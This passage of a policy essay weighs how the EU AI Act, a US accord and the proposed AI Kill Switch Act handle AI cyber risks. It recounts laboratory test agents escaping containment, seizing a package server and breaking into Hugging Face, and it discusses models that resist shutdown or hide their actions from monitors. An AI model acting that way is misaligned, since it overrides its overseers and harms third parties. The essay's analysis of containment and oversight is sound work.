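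The EU's AI Act, the most important current example, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

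The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its global revenue, even for just refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office can also send in independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can order a company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model.

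The AI Office can ask questions before anyone is harmed. If a rule had required OpenAI to stop any test in which an agent seized a machine outside its task, the June takeover of its package server would have ended the test about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic needed a simpler rule requiring it to check before each test that the machines were actually offline, which would have cost very little.

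How well a regulator enforces rules depends on how many capable inspectors it has. In June 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. A duty that begins on a model's release date also would not cover internal use before then. IAPS, a think tank, points out that leading companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them.

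Customers would hardly notice a containment duty, because a few laboratories would pay for the isolated machines and the staff to watch them. Tests before release are a bigger burden. Fortune (2026) reported that under the unpublished framework for the voluntary American review, a company's own employees might have only limited access to their model for up to 30 days. Companies that work with open-weight models didn't know whether they could take part. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked government-approved.

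Containment duties apply to laboratories, so they don't directly affect a criminal. Testing affects him only if the developer finds and fixes a weakness in its safeguards before he can use it.

### Whether the AI Act covers a laboratory's own tests

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

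OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also asked whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU.

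The companies have a good defence. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models a company uses only for such work before release. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and one of OpenAI's models was a prototype meant only for internal use.

Bloomberg's sources made the opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act partly supports them, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption is also weaker for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it, so the result may differ between models.

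The Act's exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions either. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines such testing as intentional, and neither company meant to test there. Both could also point out that the break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them.

If the companies win, the Act will constrain a laboratory least while its newest model is still untested. European lawmakers could narrow the exemption, but they would have to be careful about universities. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers may already fall under the Act. They would then have the same duties as Google or Meta, without the money or expertise to meet them. The exemption may therefore be too wide for large laboratories and too narrow for academics.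 A containment duty that applied only above a certain level of computing power would avoid much of this problem.

### The American companies' promises

The United States has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

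- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports

Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, but they face no penalty if they fail. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

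Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies later agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for common control standards and board reviews. Earlier voluntary agreements let the Commerce Department evaluate models before release. The participants are Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

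A state attorney general could argue that a laboratory that breaks these promises has deceived the public, and a victim suing for negligence could use the accord as evidence of what a careful laboratory does. But nobody can fine a company just for having no auditor. The auditor will also depend on the company for its fee, unless the January standards provide otherwise.

### Limits on who may use a model

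An American company can refuse to serve a hacker in St Petersburg, even though an American court can do little about him. Anthropic went much further in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software first.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though it was less clear how much better it was at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected defenders therefore had a head start of roughly two months.

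Roll Call (2026) reported that the Commerce Department then imposed a compulsory limit in June, using export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models.

Much of the harm from Anthropic's restriction of Mythos fell on defenders who weren't on its list. According to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, in May European officials were still trying to get access to the model, and Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. Anthropic had offered the agency access by June. A small hospital with old software may need the help more, but it would have found it much harder to get on the list.

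Checking customers' identities is a milder limit. The Italian legal scholars Fiorinelli and Zucca argue in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (2025) that anonymity weakens the deterrent effect of criminal law, and they consider identification a highly effective way to prevent misuse. But their evidence is OpenAI's published policies, and they don't measure how many crimes such checks prevent.

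A check on professional credentials might have exposed Bandcampro, who claimed to be a penetration tester. It would not have stopped the French-speaking hacktivist, because the stolen API keys belonged to customers who could have passed the check. Honest users would lose some privacy, which matters most to people such as journalists and dissidents.

Developers can also try to make a model worse at cyberattacks. China's Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

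Moonshot's approach suits open-weight models better than safety training alone does. A user can remove a model's refusals fairly easily, but has to train the model further to teach it what Moonshot left out. But defenders also lose that knowledge, which they could have used to test their own networks.

### The proposed kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system in an emergency. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

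The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer a hosted AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The department could revise these definitions, but would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

Before any emergency, a company would need the technical ability to stop its model, cut off users and suspend a risky account. The department could issue an order only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include a loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

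The company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force during that time. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. If it ignored the order, it could owe up to $20 million a day. After 25 days, the total could reach $500 million, which is the annual revenue at which the bill starts to apply to a company.

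*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not cover that attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The printed text dates from 13 July, eight days before OpenAI revealed its role.

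The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". OpenAI could also say that its agents were trying to solve the test, the goal it had given them, but by means it had never intended. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exception once a model enters a system outside the test.

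A shutdown could seriously harm lawful users. A hospital that relied on the model to schedule operations, for example, would lose the service because of somebody else's attack. Under the bill, the department is to consider such disruption and milder measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Suspending one account would often be enough to stop a criminal. But Bandcampro's eight-computer botnet probably wouldn't count as a covered incident, so the department couldn't order even an account suspension.

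A kill switch has no effect on a downloaded model, so the bill generally applies only to companies that provide a model as a service.

### Incident reports and records

The department also can't shut down an agent it doesn't know about, and even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents at Hugging Face. Requiring records and incident reports helps investigators identify an operator and can warn other companies about the method of attack.

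The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. These reports could help with an investigation, but the deadline is far too long for them to help interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

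A duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident may reward companies that don't look for one. Anthropic, for example, didn't discover its models' April break-ins until July. Lawmakers could require laboratories to review their logs regularly and to report near misses, such as the forbidden internet access that one OpenAI team saw in late May.

Under the Kill Switch bill, the public couldn't use freedom-of-information laws to obtain the non-public information in these reports. This would probably make companies more candid, but a victim might never learn that the government knew who had attacked it. A separate duty to notify victims would fix this without publishing details that other attackers could copy.

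China's rules on generative AI cover users' conduct as well as the models. Fiorinelli and Zucca explain that a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must take measures such as restricting or suspending the account, and must also keep the records and report to the authorities. In a case like Bandcampro's, this could give investigators an account and a set of logs before the victim noticed anything.

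Requiring AI companies to store conversations for longer could make them informers for governments that punish dissent. Even in a democracy, longer storage gives thieves more to steal and the police more to search, and most of these users have done nothing wrong. Criminals could still avoid the records by using an open-weight model or a stolen account.

### The problem of open-weight and foreign models

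Supporters of conduct rules can argue that all these measures are weakest against the people who most want to do harm, because those people can switch to an open-weight or foreign model.

Official tests of Kimi K3 support part of this argument. American and British evaluators asked it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed reported that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it a way into the network. Moonshot later released the model's weights.

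An attacker who switched to Kimi K3 in mid-2026 would have lost a good deal of ability but still had a useful tool. Rules on the leading models could therefore give defenders some time. The amount of time depends on how fast open-weight models improve, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score suggests they are improving quickly.

The EU can apply its AI Act to a Chinese developer that puts a model on the European market. Fining a company with no European assets would be harder, and an order to withdraw an open-weight model wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

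The existence of Kimi K3 is a reasonable objection to limits on customers, but it has little bearing on whether a laboratory should monitor its own tests. In an interview reported by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu answered critics by saying that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. Those were laboratory accidents involving models that OpenAI and Anthropic were running themselves, and neither company could have avoided a containment rule by downloading a different model.

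Regulators can also identify the leading laboratories easily, whereas investigators may need years to identify one botnet operator. The White House accord needed only six signatures, and the AI Office knew which companies to contact. Unlike most hackers, the laboratories can also pay fines. A fine of 3% of revenue could still be too small to deter a company that expected to earn more by releasing its model a few months earlier. An order to withdraw the model would be harder for the company to treat as a business expense.

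### Combining penalties with duties

Fiorinelli and Zucca argue for combining criminal law, compulsory duties and voluntary measures. They think people who commit crimes with AI should remain responsible for them. Because an AI company usually can't foresee what a particular customer will do, Fiorinelli and Zucca would have it prosecuted only if it was complicit. They would otherwise give companies clear duties in advance to identify customers and manage the risk of misuse, much as banks must guard against money laundering.

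They recognise that companies may overreact by blocking lawful requests along with criminal ones. Their paper expressly excludes AI systems that behave criminally on their own, so it offers more guidance on the dental-clinic botnet than on the Hugging Face case. Still, their reasoning applies even more strongly to a laboratory's own tests, because OpenAI chose the task, the model and the safeguards, whereas Google had to guess what Bandcampro was doing.

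One sensible approach would keep criminal penalties for deliberate attackers and add containment duties for laboratories. Laboratories could have to isolate hacking tests from the internet, monitor them live, stop them if an agent gets out, and promptly tell any victims. These duties would place few burdens on ordinary customers, and companies that merely use agents could remain subject to negligence law.

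Specific duties would also give juries a published standard to apply to the "reasonable safeguards" offence that Senators Hawley and Murphy propose. That standard might prove too weak, so compliance could count in a company's favour without automatically defeating a victim's lawsuit.

Reporting duties and prosecutions can work against each other. An engineer who reports an escape may give prosecutors evidence that her company knew the risk. If she expects them to use it, she may write less down. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by giving some protection to people who report mistakes promptly. The Kill Switch bill would offer weaker protection by requiring the department to consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine.

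Limits on access work best when combined with help for defenders. A two-month delay achieves little if the hospitals that need fixes can't use the restricted model or afford to have the fixes installed. Governments could reserve some early access for public services and pay for the installation. They could also approve investigators in advance so that safety filters don't block their investigations the way they did at Hugging Face.

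The US government may soon need such a combination for its own hackers. A presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 created a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not rule out AI agents. The paper recommends realistic testing, live monitoring, a way to shut the agents down, tamper-proof logs, and stronger penalties for negligent or reckless contractors. A contractor with permission to attack a gang's server might lose control of an agent, which could then enter a hospital's network. The contractor's staff would have intended to attack the gang but not the hospital, so prosecutors would face much the same difficulty as they do with OpenAI.
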